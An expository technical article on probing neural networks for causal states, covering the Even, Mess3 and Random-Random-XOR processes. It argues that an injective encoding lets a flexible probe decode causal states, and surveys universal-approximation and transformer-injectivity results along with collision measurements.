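# Probe expressivity and the decoding of causal states from neural networks

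## Causal states, belief states and probes

Probing is a method for finding out what a trained neural network has stored. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its internal activations, and trains a second, usually much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain the property in a form that this probe can read. Any further conclusion depends a good deal on the probe's expressivity, the range of functions it can learn.

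The causal state is a concept from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of statistical physics in the late 1980s. A causal state summarizes everything in a sequence of past symbols that matters for future symbols, so it is a natural thing to look for inside a network trained to predict the next symbol. For simple artificial sources, researchers can also calculate the causal states exactly, so they know the right answer before they examine the network.

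### Pasts that predict alike

A stochastic process over a finite alphabet is an endless sequence of random variables, each of which takes one of finitely many symbols as its value. The process is stationary if every finite word $w$ has the same probability wherever in the sequence one looks for it:

$$\Pr(X_t \dots X_{t+L-1} = w) = \Pr(X_0 \dots X_{L-1} = w) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all } w \text{ of length } L.$$

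The past, written $x_{:t}$, is the sequence of symbols observed up to now. The future, $X_{t:}$, is everything that comes after. Two pasts are equivalent when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$x_{:t} \sim x'_{:t} \iff \Pr(X_{t:} \mid x_{:t}) = \Pr(X_{t:} \mid x'_{:t}).$$

A causal state is a class of this equivalence, and the function $\epsilon$ sends each past to its class. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe how the classes arise. We first group all pasts by the probabilities they give for the next symbol, then split each group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the groups that remain when no further splitting is possible. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another, and the definition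 does not refer to intervening on the process.

The running example is the Even process, which has two causal states, A and B. From A the process emits a 0 and stays in A, or emits a 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B it always emits a 1 and returns to A. So 1s come in blocks of even length, with 0s between them. Once an observer has seen a 0, the state is A if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and B if it is odd. The pasts 0, 011 and 10011 all lie in A, and after each of them the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pasts 01 and 0111 lie in B, and after them a 1 is certain. Over a long run the process spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B.

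Appending a symbol to a past yields a new past, so the causal states inherit transitions. The states together with these transitions form the process's epsilon-machine. Its transition matrices, one for each symbol $x$, have entries $T^{(x)}_{ij} = \Pr(s_j, x \mid s_i)$, the probability of emitting $x$ and moving to state $j$ when the process is in state $i$. For the Even process, with A first and B second,

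$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An epsilon-machine is always unifilar, meaning that the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state, even though the symbol itself is random. It is also as small as a perfect predictor can be. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes causal states as minimal sufficient statistics. They are sufficient because, given the causal state, the rest of the past adds nothing to the prediction. They are minimal because any other summary that predicts equally well must make at least the same distinctions.

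The Even process has only two causal states, but no fixed window of recent symbols is enough to track them. For any $k$, a 0 followed by $k$ 1s and a 0 followed by $k+1$ 1s end in the same $k$ symbols, but the runs of 1s differ in parity, so the process is in different states. It therefore has infinite Markov order (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025, *Agentic Information Theory*). A predictor has to count the 1s since the last 0 modulo 2, however long the run, or do something equivalent.

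### Hidden Markov models and belief states

The epsilon-machine is one kind of hidden Markov model. In general, a hidden Markov model has a finite set of hidden states and a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each symbol, with entries defined as above, but it need not be unifilar. Many models can generate the same process. An observer who knows the model sees only the symbols and must infer the hidden state from them.

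The belief state is the row vector $\eta$ of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states, given the past. Before any symbol arrives, $\eta$ is the long-run distribution over hidden states. When symbol $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator weighs each hidden state by how well it accounts for the symbol, and the denominator, which is the probability of seeing $x$ at all, makes the entries sum to one.

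On the Even process, the observer's belief starts at (2/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is 0, the belief becomes (1, 0), because only A can emit a 0. If the first symbol is 1, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2). A second 1 returns it to (2/3, 1/3), and it alternates between these two values until a 0 arrives, after which the observer is always certain of the state. The Even process therefore has four belief states. Two are recurrent, meaning that they keep coming back, and these are the causal states A and B. The other two are transient. They matter in practice because a network reads finite pasts, and 1 in 32 pasts of ten symbols contains no 0, in which case the parity rule does not determine the state.

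The belief state determines the probability of any future word, $\Pr(w \mid \text{past}) = \eta\, T^{(w_1)} \cdots T^{(w_n)} \mathbf{1}$, so two pasts that lead to the same belief must share a causal state. Pasts that share a causal state can still lead to different beliefs if the generator has more hidden states than it needs. For example, a generator of fair coin tosses could have two hidden states that merely record the last toss. The observer would then move between two beliefs, though the process has a single causal state. Once such duplicates are merged, the recurrent belief states and the causal states correspond exactly, as *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (2020) notes.

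A small generator can nevertheless have infinitely many belief states. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, work through a case with two hidden states, the Simple Nonunifilar Source. Call its symbols $a$ and $b$. From state 1 it always emits $a$, and then stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability. From state 2 it either emits $a$ and stays, or emits $b$ and returns to state 1, again with equal probability. Seeing a $b$ tells the observer that the source is in state 1. Suppose that $n$ symbols $a$ follow. The source may have stayed in state 1 throughout, which has probability $2^{-n}$, or it may have moved to state 2 at any one of $n$ moments, and each of those routes also has probability $2^{-n}$. The belief is therefore

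$$\eta = \left( \frac{1}{n+1},\ \frac{n}{n+1} \right),$$

and the probability that the next symbol is $b$ equals $n / (2(n+1))$. This value is different for every $n$, so no two of these pasts belong together, and a two-state generator has produced an infinite set of causal states. The trouble starts in state 1, where the symbol $a$ does not reveal which way the source went. This example is a mild one, since its beliefs can at least be listed one after another. Generators that are not unifilar usually have uncountably many.

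### Two generators: Mess3 and Random-Random-XOR

Much of the experimental work uses two further processes. Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, one symbol belonging to each state. At every step the hidden state stays as it is with probability $y = 1 - 2x$, or jumps to each of the other two with probability $x$. The generator then emits the new state's own symbol with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other two symbols with probability $\beta = (1-\alpha)/2$. Each entry in the matrices that *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) prints is the product of these two probabilities:

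$$T^{(z)}_{ij} = m_{ij}\, e_j(z),$$

where $m_{ij}$ is $y$ if $i = j$ and $x$ otherwise, and $e_j(z)$ is $\alpha$ if $z$ is state $j$'s own symbol and $\beta$ otherwise. Staying in the first state and emitting its own symbol, 0, therefore has probability $\alpha y$.

Each symbol is thus a noisy report of a slowly changing state, and the observer never becomes certain. With $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, the past 01 leads to the belief (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while 10 leads to (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The order matters because the state is more likely to have changed since the older symbol. Any belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Seeing a symbol maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards that symbol's corner. Each further symbol does the same to the copies, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. If neither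 $\alpha$ nor $x$ equals 1/3, different beliefs give different probabilities for the next symbol, so each belief is a separate causal state. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) points out that the emitted symbols have infinite Markov order, although the hidden states form an ordinary Markov chain. The process is still a standard test case; *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) includes it among four families of generators.

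Random-Random-XOR emits two fair random bits, then their exclusive-or (1 if the two bits differ, 0 if they agree), and then starts again. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes two out of three symbols as completely random and the third as following from them. The process can be generated with five hidden states: one for the start of a triple, two for the value of the first bit, and two for the value the third bit must take. The generator is unifilar, so an observer who knows where the triples begin can track the hidden state exactly. An observer who doesn't know must work out the alignment from the symbols. Suppose the first four are 0010. The first three cannot be a triple, since 0 and 0 would require a 0, and the last three cannot be one either, since 0 and 1 would require a 1. The final two symbols must therefore open a new triple, and the next symbol must be a 1. The process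 has 36 belief states, five in which the observer is certain of the hidden state and 31 in which the observer is still working out the alignment.

This process is useful for probing because its next-symbol probabilities reveal little about the causal state. The next symbol is a fair coin toss at the start of a triple, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. These are three different causal states, but telling them apart requires the probabilities of the next two symbols together. A network could therefore give the right next-symbol probabilities at one position without distinguishing the three states there. On Mess3, by contrast, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief.

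### Activations, encodings and information

Each layer of a neural network turns one vector, or list of numbers, into another, and these numbers are the network's activations. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector for every position in the input. At each position, a layer calculates an update from the vectors there and at earlier positions, then adds it to the current vector. The running total is called the residual stream. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3. Its residual stream had 64 numbers at each position, and they found that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) could recover the belief states from them.

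At a fixed layer and position, the network assigns an activation vector to every past. This assignment is the encoding, $f$. An encoding is injective if it sends different pasts to different vectors, that is, if $f(x_{:t}) = f(x'_{:t})$ only when $x_{:t} = x'_{:t}$. Someone with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power could then work out the whole past from the vector. The map $\epsilon$ from pasts to causal states is far from injective whenever many pasts share a state. A network that kept only the parity of the 1s would still predict the Even process perfectly once a 0 had appeared, even though its encoding would also be far from injective.

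Information theory puts numbers on such losses. The entropy of a random variable $X$ is

$$H[X] = -\sum_x \Pr(X = x) \log_2 \Pr(X = x),$$

measured in bits. It is the average uncertainty about $X$, or roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that a good questioner needs to pin the value down. The causal state of the Even process, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The conditional entropy $H[X \mid Y]$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is in hand, and the mutual information is the difference between the two:

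$$I[X; Y] = H[X] - H[X \mid Y].$$

Suppose an observer of the Even process sees only the latest symbol. With probability 1/3 the symbol is 0, and the state is certainly A. Otherwise it is 1, and A and B are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The conditional entropy is therefore 2/3 of a bit, and the latest symbol carries only about 0.25 bits about the causal state. A past that contains a 0 leaves no uncertainty. Mutual information does not depend on how hard the relation between $X$ and $Y$ is to compute, whether that means finding the parity of a thousand symbols or reading the last one.

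### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for causal states, a researcher freezes the network's weights and feeds it many pasts from a known process. For each past, the researcher stores the activation vector $a$ and computes the correct label from the generator. On the Even process, the label is A or B, and pasts without a 0 need their own labels or must be left out. On Mess3, where the causal states form a continuum, the label is the belief vector $b$, and the task is regression instead of classification.

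A linear probe predicts with an affine map, $Wa + c$. For regression, the researcher chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ to minimise the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true beliefs. For classification, each entry of $Wa + c$ is the score of one causal state. Training adjusts the scores so that the correct state gets a high probability, and the probe predicts the state with the highest score. A nonlinear probe adds at least one more layer, for example $V\sigma(Wa + c) + d$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. With 64 activations and three outputs, a linear probe has 195 adjustable numbers, while a two-layer probe with 256 hidden units has 17,411. The probe family is the set of functions available in training, such as all affine maps or all two-layer networks of a given width.

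Researchers must score a probe on held-out pasts, meaning pasts not used to train it, because a flexible probe can memorize its training examples. Short pasts recur often in sampled data, so researchers must also check that no past appears in both the training and held-out sets. In one check, Shai and colleagues fitted their affine map on 20% of the inputs and measured its error on the other 80%. The usual score for classification is accuracy, which must be compared with a baseline. On the Even process, for example, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts A is right two-thirds of the time. A property is decodable from the activations, relative to a stated probe family, if some member of that family predicts it on held-out pasts.

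Suppose a network is trained on the Even process, and a two-layer probe identifies the correct causal state for 99% of held-out pasts. The network may have tracked the parity symbol by symbol and stored the result, or it may have stored the symbols, from which the probe then computed the parity. The accuracy is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed the causal state.

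## Why an injective encoding lets a flexible probe recover causal states

If a network stores the symbols of the Even process so that no two pasts share an activation vector, a flexible enough probe can identify the causal state, even if the network never works out a parity. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The causal state is a function of the past.
2. The encoding is injective, so the past is a function of the activation vector.
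3. The probe family contains the composition of these two functions, which leads from the vector to the past and from the past to the causal state, or at least a good approximation to it.
4. Training finds this function or approximation, and it holds on pasts outside the training set.

If all four conditions are true, the causal states are decodable. None of these conditions requires the network to have computed the causal states or to have any use for them.

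The causal state is a function of the past by definition, since $\epsilon$ assigns every past to exactly one class. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, draw the entropy of the causal state as a region inside the entropy of the past, which means that no uncertainty about the state remains once the past is known. In Mess3, however, the generator's hidden state is not a function of the past. After the past 01, the most likely hidden state has a probability of only 0.59, so even a perfect probe would be wrong 41% of the time. The belief state is a function of the past, so researchers use it as the label instead.

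### Why the function exists

Let $P$ be the set of pasts and $f$ the encoding. The set $f(P)$ contains the activation vectors that the network can actually produce. Since $f$ is injective, each vector $a$ in $f(P)$ comes from exactly one past, $f^{-1}(a)$. Define

$$g(a) = \epsilon\big(f^{-1}(a)\big) \quad \text{for } a \in f(P).$$

Then $g(f(x)) = \epsilon(f^{-1}(f(x))) = \epsilon(x)$ for every past $x$, so a probe that computes $g$ never makes a mistake. Outside $f(P)$, $g$ can take any values, because the network never produces those vectors.

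The proof puts no limit on how complicated $g$ may be. For example, a network that stored every past encrypted with the same key would still have an injective encoding, so $g$ would exist, but computing it would require decrypting the past and then finding its causal state. The proof therefore does not establish that a real probe can represent $g$, even approximately.

### What universal approximation adds

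Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, prove that a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units can take any prescribed values at $n$ distinct points. The Even process can produce 232 different pasts of ten symbols. If the encoding maps them to 232 different vectors, a probe with one hidden layer of 232 units can label each past correctly. Injectivity matters because any probe would give the same label to two pasts that shared a vector.

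With no limit on the length of the past, the number of vectors is infinite and the probe has to approximate. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considers a cube divided into finitely many regions, one for each class, and a target function $h$ that equals $j$ everywhere in region $j$. The approximating function is a sum of the form

$$G(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(y_j \cdot a + \theta_j),$$

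where $\sigma$ is a continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. This is a probe with one hidden layer of $N$ units. Cybenko proves that for any $\delta > 0$, some such sum lies within $\delta$ of the target everywhere except on a set of volume at most $\delta$.

That sounds like what a probe needs, but there is a gap. As Cybenko notes, the theorem does not fix where the errors lie. There are only countably many finite pasts, so their activation vectors take up no volume whatever, and every one of them could fall inside the small set of errors. A more general theorem by Hornik and colleagues closes the gap. They allow any probability distribution $\mu$ over inputs in place of volume, and show that for every measurable target $h$ and every $\delta > 0$ there is a network with one hidden layer for which

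$$\mu\{a : |G(a) - h(a)| > \delta\} < \delta.$$

We can let $\mu$ be the distribution of the network's activations on pasts from the process. If $\delta$ is below 1/2, rounding $G$ to the nearest whole number gives the right causal state on all but a fraction $\delta$ of pasts. The theorem also covers functions with several outputs, so it applies to a probe that predicts the belief vectors of Mess3.

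These theorems establish what a probe can represent, but not how many hidden units a given accuracy takes or whether training will find the weights, which also depends on how many pasts the researcher can sample. Hornik and colleagues conclude that if a network with a hidden layer does badly in some application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. When a probe does badly, inadequate learning and too few hidden units are faults of the probe. Only the lack of a deterministic relation is a fact about the network under study, and it would mean that the network gives the same vector to pasts with different causal states. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the causal state is missing from the activations, unless the researcher can rule out the probe's own faults.

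### Less than injectivity is enough

The proof that $g$ exists used injectivity for one purpose only, to make sure that each vector goes with a single causal state. It's enough to assume that directly:

$$f(x) = f(x') \implies \epsilon(x) = \epsilon(x').$$

Error-free decoding is possible exactly when this condition holds. If it holds, let $g(a)$ be the causal state shared by all the pasts whose vector is $a$. A probe that computes $g$ makes no errors. If the condition fails, two pasts with different causal states have the same vector, so every probe gives them the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

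Very different encodings satisfy this condition. On the Even process (leaving aside pasts without a 0), an encoding that stores every symbol satisfies it, and so does one that keeps only the parity of the number of 1s since the last 0. An encoding that keeps only the latest symbol does not, because a 1 leaves A and B equally likely, and even the best probe is right only 2/3 of the time.

A network that predicts well enough must also satisfy the condition, whether or not it keeps every past distinct. This follows from a result that Shalizi and Crutchfield call the Refinement Lemma. They consider every possible rule for sorting pasts into classes. Write $\hat{R}$ for the class that such a rule assigns to the current past, $S$ for the causal state and $X_{t:t+L}$ for the next $L$ symbols. The rule is a "prescient rival" of the causal states if it predicts futures of every length equally well:

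$$H[X_{t:t+L} \mid \hat{R}] = H[X_{t:t+L} \mid S] \quad \text{for all } L \geq 1.$$

The lemma states that for each class $\hat{\rho}$ of a prescient rival there is a causal state $\sigma$, and a subset $\hat{\rho}_0 \subset \hat{\rho}$ of probability zero (possibly empty), such that

$$\hat{\rho} \setminus \hat{\rho}_0 \subseteq \sigma.$$

Apart from a set of pasts with total probability zero, every class of a maximally predictive rule lies inside a single causal state. The rule may still split a causal state into several classes.

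The proof uses the fact that the entropy of a mixture of probability distributions is at least the average of their entropies, with equality only if the distributions are all the same. Suppose a class contained pasts from two causal states, each with positive probability. Its distribution over futures would be a mixture of two different distributions, so for some $L$ its uncertainty about the next $L$ symbols would be higher than the average uncertainty given the causal state, which contradicts the assumption. In the Even process, an observer who knows the causal state has one bit of uncertainty about the next symbol in A and none in B, an average of 0.667 bits. An observer who lumps A and B together expects a 0 with probability 1/3 and so has 0.918 bits of uncertainty, about a quarter of a bit more per symbol.

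To apply the lemma to a network, we put two pasts in the same class whenever they have the same activation vector. If the vectors predict the whole future as well as the full past does, then they determine the causal states, except on a set of pasts with probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield construct the corresponding function from classes to causal states, which plays the role of $g$ here. A sufficiently flexible probe can therefore recover the causal states from any network that predicts this well, regardless of how the network does it. The lemma doesn't limit how fine the classes can be, and even the rule that gives each past its own class is a prescient rival.

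Predicting the whole future can require more distinctions than predicting the next $L$ symbols. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that two pasts may give the same probabilities for the next $L$ symbols and different ones after that. A rule that merges them would still predict the next $L$ symbols perfectly well. For example, the three coin-toss states of Random-Random-XOR give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones later, so the lemma does not guarantee that a vector used only to predict the next symbol will separate them. Injectivity does guarantee this, because it gives different pasts different vectors.

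### The Even process as a binary fraction

Here is an encoding in which every step can be followed. It turns a past of $n$ symbols into one number by reading the symbols as the digits of a binary fraction, with the newest first. If $x_1$ is the latest symbol, $x_2$ the one before it, and so on,

$$f(x) = \frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{x_2}{4} + \frac{x_3}{8} + \dots + \frac{x_n}{2^n}.$$

The past 10011 becomes 0.11001 in binary, or 0.78125. Different pasts of the same length give different numbers, so the encoding is injective. Computing it requires no understanding of the Even process, because adding a new symbol only means shifting the digits one place to the right and putting the symbol immediately after the binary point.

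The causal state depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. A past that ends in 0 has a fraction below 1/2. If exactly one 1 follows the last 0, the fraction begins 0.10 and lies between 1/2 and 3/4; if two follow, it begins 0.110 and lies between 3/4 and 7/8. In general, a past with $k$ trailing 1s has a fraction in the interval $[1 - 2^{-k}, 1 - 2^{-(k+1)})$. The two causal states therefore alternate along the line, in ever shorter intervals.

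| Activation | 1s since the last 0 | Causal state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1/2) | 0 | A | 1/3 |
| [1/2, 3/4) | 1 | B | 1/6 |
| [3/4, 7/8) | 2 | A | 1/6 |
| [7/8, 15/16) | 3 | B | 1/12 |
| [15/16, 31/32) | 4 | A | 1/12 |

The probabilities apply to long pasts, where the chance of having seen no 0 is negligible (about one in a million for 40 symbols). For this encoding, the function $g$ has an explicit formula. The number of trailing 1s is $k = \lfloor -\log_2(1-a) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the state is A if $k$ is even and B if it is odd.

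A linear probe on a single number can only compare it with a threshold. If the probe assigns A below 1/2 and B above, it is right about all pasts that end in 0, which have probability 1/3, and all pasts in B, which also have probability 1/3. Its accuracy is therefore 2/3, no better than always choosing A. A threshold at 7/8 also gives 2/3, and no other threshold does better. Someone who tried only this probe would conclude that the activation contained no information about the causal state, although the activation determines the state completely.

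With two cuts, at 1/2 and 3/4, a probe can answer A, B and A in turn. Its only errors are the pasts in B above 7/8, whose probabilities are 1/12, 1/24, 1/48 and so on, adding up to 1/6, and so it scores 5/6. A third cut brings no improvement. Four cuts score 11/12, and each further pair halves the error, so that with $2m$ cuts the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{3 \cdot 2^m}.$$

Twelve cuts are enough to exceed 99% accuracy. A two-layer probe can make them with twelve hidden units if each unit is a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at some point on the line. The probe is then equivalent to a list of cases (no trailing 1s, one, two, three and so on) with the right answer for each. The probe computes the parity, since the encoding contains only the symbols in order.

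A second encoding could have two numbers, the same binary fraction and a parity bit $p$, which is 0 in state A and 1 in state B. A linear probe can then classify the states without error by ignoring the fraction and putting a single threshold at $p = 1/2$. The two encodings hold the same information, since an observer with unlimited computing power could calculate $p$ from the fraction, but including $p$ leaves the probe less computation to do. A two-layer probe with a few dozen hidden units would score close to 100% on both encodings, so we could not tell from its accuracy which one the network used.

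### Other labels work as well

The same argument works for any labels, not only causal states. If the encoding $f$ is injective and $\ell$ is any function that gives each past a label, then $\ell(f^{-1}(a))$ recovers the label from the activation vector $a$, just as $g$ recovers the causal state. The approximation theorems also apply to this function, since they hold for any measurable target.

A probe can decode the causal states of a process that did not generate the data. Suppose that in some other process the probability of a 1 depends on the last two symbols and is different for each of the four possible pairs. Its causal states are the pairs 00, 10, 01 and 11. We can label pasts from the Even process with these states, even though the Even process never follows that rule. The binary fraction places the four pairs in the four quarters of the line, in that order, so three cuts recover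 them without error. Three cuts recover the Even process's own causal states only five times out of six. A researcher who relied on decoding accuracy alone would therefore favor the wrong process.

A flexible probe can also decode random labels. For example, a coin toss can assign a label to each possible sequence of eight symbols, and every past can take the label of its last eight. The Even process allows 88 such sequences, and in the binary fraction each occupies its own interval of width 1/256. The probe needs a cut only where neighbouring sequences have different labels, which happens at about 44 of the 87 boundaries on average, so 87 step units are enough to represent any of the $2^{88}$ possible labellings. If all 88 sequences occur in the training data, what the probe learns will also hold for longer pasts it has never seen.

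The premise about unseen pasts does rule out some labellings. If a separate coin toss set the label of each complete past, a large enough probe could fit the training set but would do no better than chance on new pasts, because the old labels contain no information about the new ones. Success on held-out data therefore shows that the labels follow a pattern the probe could learn from its training pasts. Causal states usually follow such a pattern, but so do many other functions of the past.

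Some of those functions are causal states for a different prediction task. Baltieri and colleagues describe an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment containing one hidden bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, action 1 leaves it unchanged, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. Predicting the observations under any possible series of future actions requires a belief about the bit. Long runs of action 1 can produce infinitely many different beliefs, so this task has infinitely many causal states. The agent is a controller with three memory states, and predicting its actions requires only finitely many causal states. Predicting the actions and observations that the agent and environment actually produce together also requires only finitely many. In general, the three tasks sort the same histories into different classes. If a network encoded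 those histories injectively, flexible probes could recover the causal states for all three tasks, whichever one the network had learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) reached the same conclusion about grammar in language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They write that if a representation is lossless, a probe that is flexible enough and sees enough examples "can learn *any* task on top of it". "Lossless" means injective, and their definition of a task as a function from sentences to labels supplies the remaining premise. As a remedy, they propose the control task, which measures how well the same probe learns labels that are random by design.

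### The data processing inequality and the retina

In information theory, a general rule lies behind all this. By the data processing inequality, no calculation performed on some data can increase the information that the data carry about anything else. If $T$ is any property of interest and $X$ is the past, then

$$I[T; X] \geq I[T; f(X)].$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply the inequality to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In their case $X$ is a sentence and $T$ is a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different contexts. Their reason is that there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors, so a coincidence should have probability zero; later work has replaced this plausibility argument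 with proofs for transformers. Given the assumption, they can use the inequality a second time, on the calculation that turns the vectors back into the sentence:

$$I[T; X] \geq I[T; f(X)] \geq I[T; f^{-1}(f(X))] = I[T; X].$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned.

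Scores from real probes can seem to violate the inequality, which concerns what an ideal probe could find. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as any vector that depends on the word alone. For Turkish, however, Pimentel and colleagues measured 0.36 bits of remaining uncertainty with BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits with simple word vectors. They attribute such results to the difficulty of fitting the probe on a finite training set.

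It also applies from one layer to the next. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that if each layer depends only on the layer before it, any feature that an unrestricted probe can decode from one layer can also be decoded from every earlier layer. In a transformer, this holds for the vectors at all positions taken together, but not for the current position's vector alone, which initially encodes only the latest symbol and can gain information about the causal state from earlier positions as it passes through the layers. If every layer is injective, an unrestricted probe can decode the same features from all of them, so it can't identify the layer where the network computes the causal state.

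Neuroscientists met this problem before machine learning researchers did, and Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call it "decoding from the retina". The activity of the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, depends on the pattern of light that falls on it, so a good enough classifier could use that activity to tell whether a person is looking at a face or a chair. The classifier's success would show that the signals needed for recognition had reached the eye, which we already knew, but not that the retina recognises faces or that later stages use the feature in the form the classifier extracts. Ivanova and colleagues make the same point about networks. Experiments that alter the activations face a similar difficulty when the map from activations to causal states is unrestricted.

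Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would provide insight into language but not into the representation. The same is true of causal states. For long pasts of the Even process, a perfect probe on any injective encoding would recover 0.918 bits of information about the causal state, which a researcher can calculate from the two transition matrices before training a network.

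## Where the argument can fail in real networks

The causal state is a function of the past by definition, so the first premise always holds. The other three depend on the network and the probe: the encoding is injective, the probe family contains a good enough decoder, and training finds that decoder. Injectivity is the easiest of these to establish for transformers, at least in exact arithmetic.

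### A proof of injectivity for transformers

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different pasts almost never produce the same activation vector in a transformer, even though several of its operations discard information individually. Layer normalization, for example, rescales vectors to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost identical.

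Let $\theta$ be the list of all the network's weights, and $r(s; \theta)$ the vector that the final layer produces at the last position of an input $s$. The theorem applies to a transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. Its initial weights come from any distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform one, and it trains for any finite number $T$ of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

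$$s \neq s' \implies r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T) \quad \text{for all inputs } s, s'.$$

The proof holds the inputs fixed and varies the weights. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions and quotients with a nonzero denominator. A transformer consists of such functions. Attention weights are exponentials divided by a positive sum, layer normalization divides by the square root of a positive number, and the usual activation functions, such as GELU, are analytic. So $r(s; \theta)$ is real-analytic in $\theta$.

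Now take two different inputs and define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the two inputs collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, in the way that a curve takes up no area in a plane. To exclude the first possibility, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the inputs. If they differ in length or in their last symbol, we can switch off everything except the vectors for the last symbol and its position, and make those vectors different. If they differ only earlier, we can set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the symbol there. Collisions between these two inputs therefore fill a set of measure zero. The same is true for all pairs together, because there are only finitely many. For the 59,049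 possible Mess3 pasts of ten symbols, there are about 1.7 billion pairs.

Training keeps the weights out of the collision set with probability one. One step of gradient descent on a loss $L$ is the map $\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$. The determinant of its matrix of derivatives is again real-analytic, and Nikolaou and colleagues find a weight setting where it is not zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, $\phi$ is locally invertible, so it can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten a region with positive volume into a set with none. The weights therefore still have a density after the step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step, including steps on small batches of data.

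Nothing in the proof depends on what the network has learned. An untrained transformer is as injective as a trained one.

### The assumptions and the exceptions

An ordinary design choice could most easily break the assumption that the activation function is analytic, but all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked satisfy it. Their paper also describes exceptions that someone could build by hand. If two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding vector, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Two identical position vectors can also produce a collision if the other weights suppress every other sign of position.

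von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer. For each layer, either some pair of inputs collides whatever the weights are, or almost every choice of weights makes the layer injective. The guarantee does not cover training with clipped gradients or low-precision updates, and the popular ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, is outside its formal scope.

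One exception, which matters for the Even process, is a transformer with no position vectors whose input is all 1s. Attention then averages identical vectors, which returns the same vector, so 111 and 1111 produce the same activations at every layer. Models such as Llama, which encode position only by rotating the vectors that determine the attention weights, have the same problem unless the input begins with a special start symbol. A 0 anywhere in the past removes the exact collision, but long runs of 1s remain difficult.

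### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained language models. They sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed corpus and Python code, recorded the vector at the last position of each, and compared all roughly 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distances were well above $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision, and grew with depth.

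| Layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4-mini | TinyStories-33M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| Middle | 0.129 | 0.187 | 1.336 | 1.434 |
| Last | 0.620 | 1.274 | 9.020 | 2.793 |

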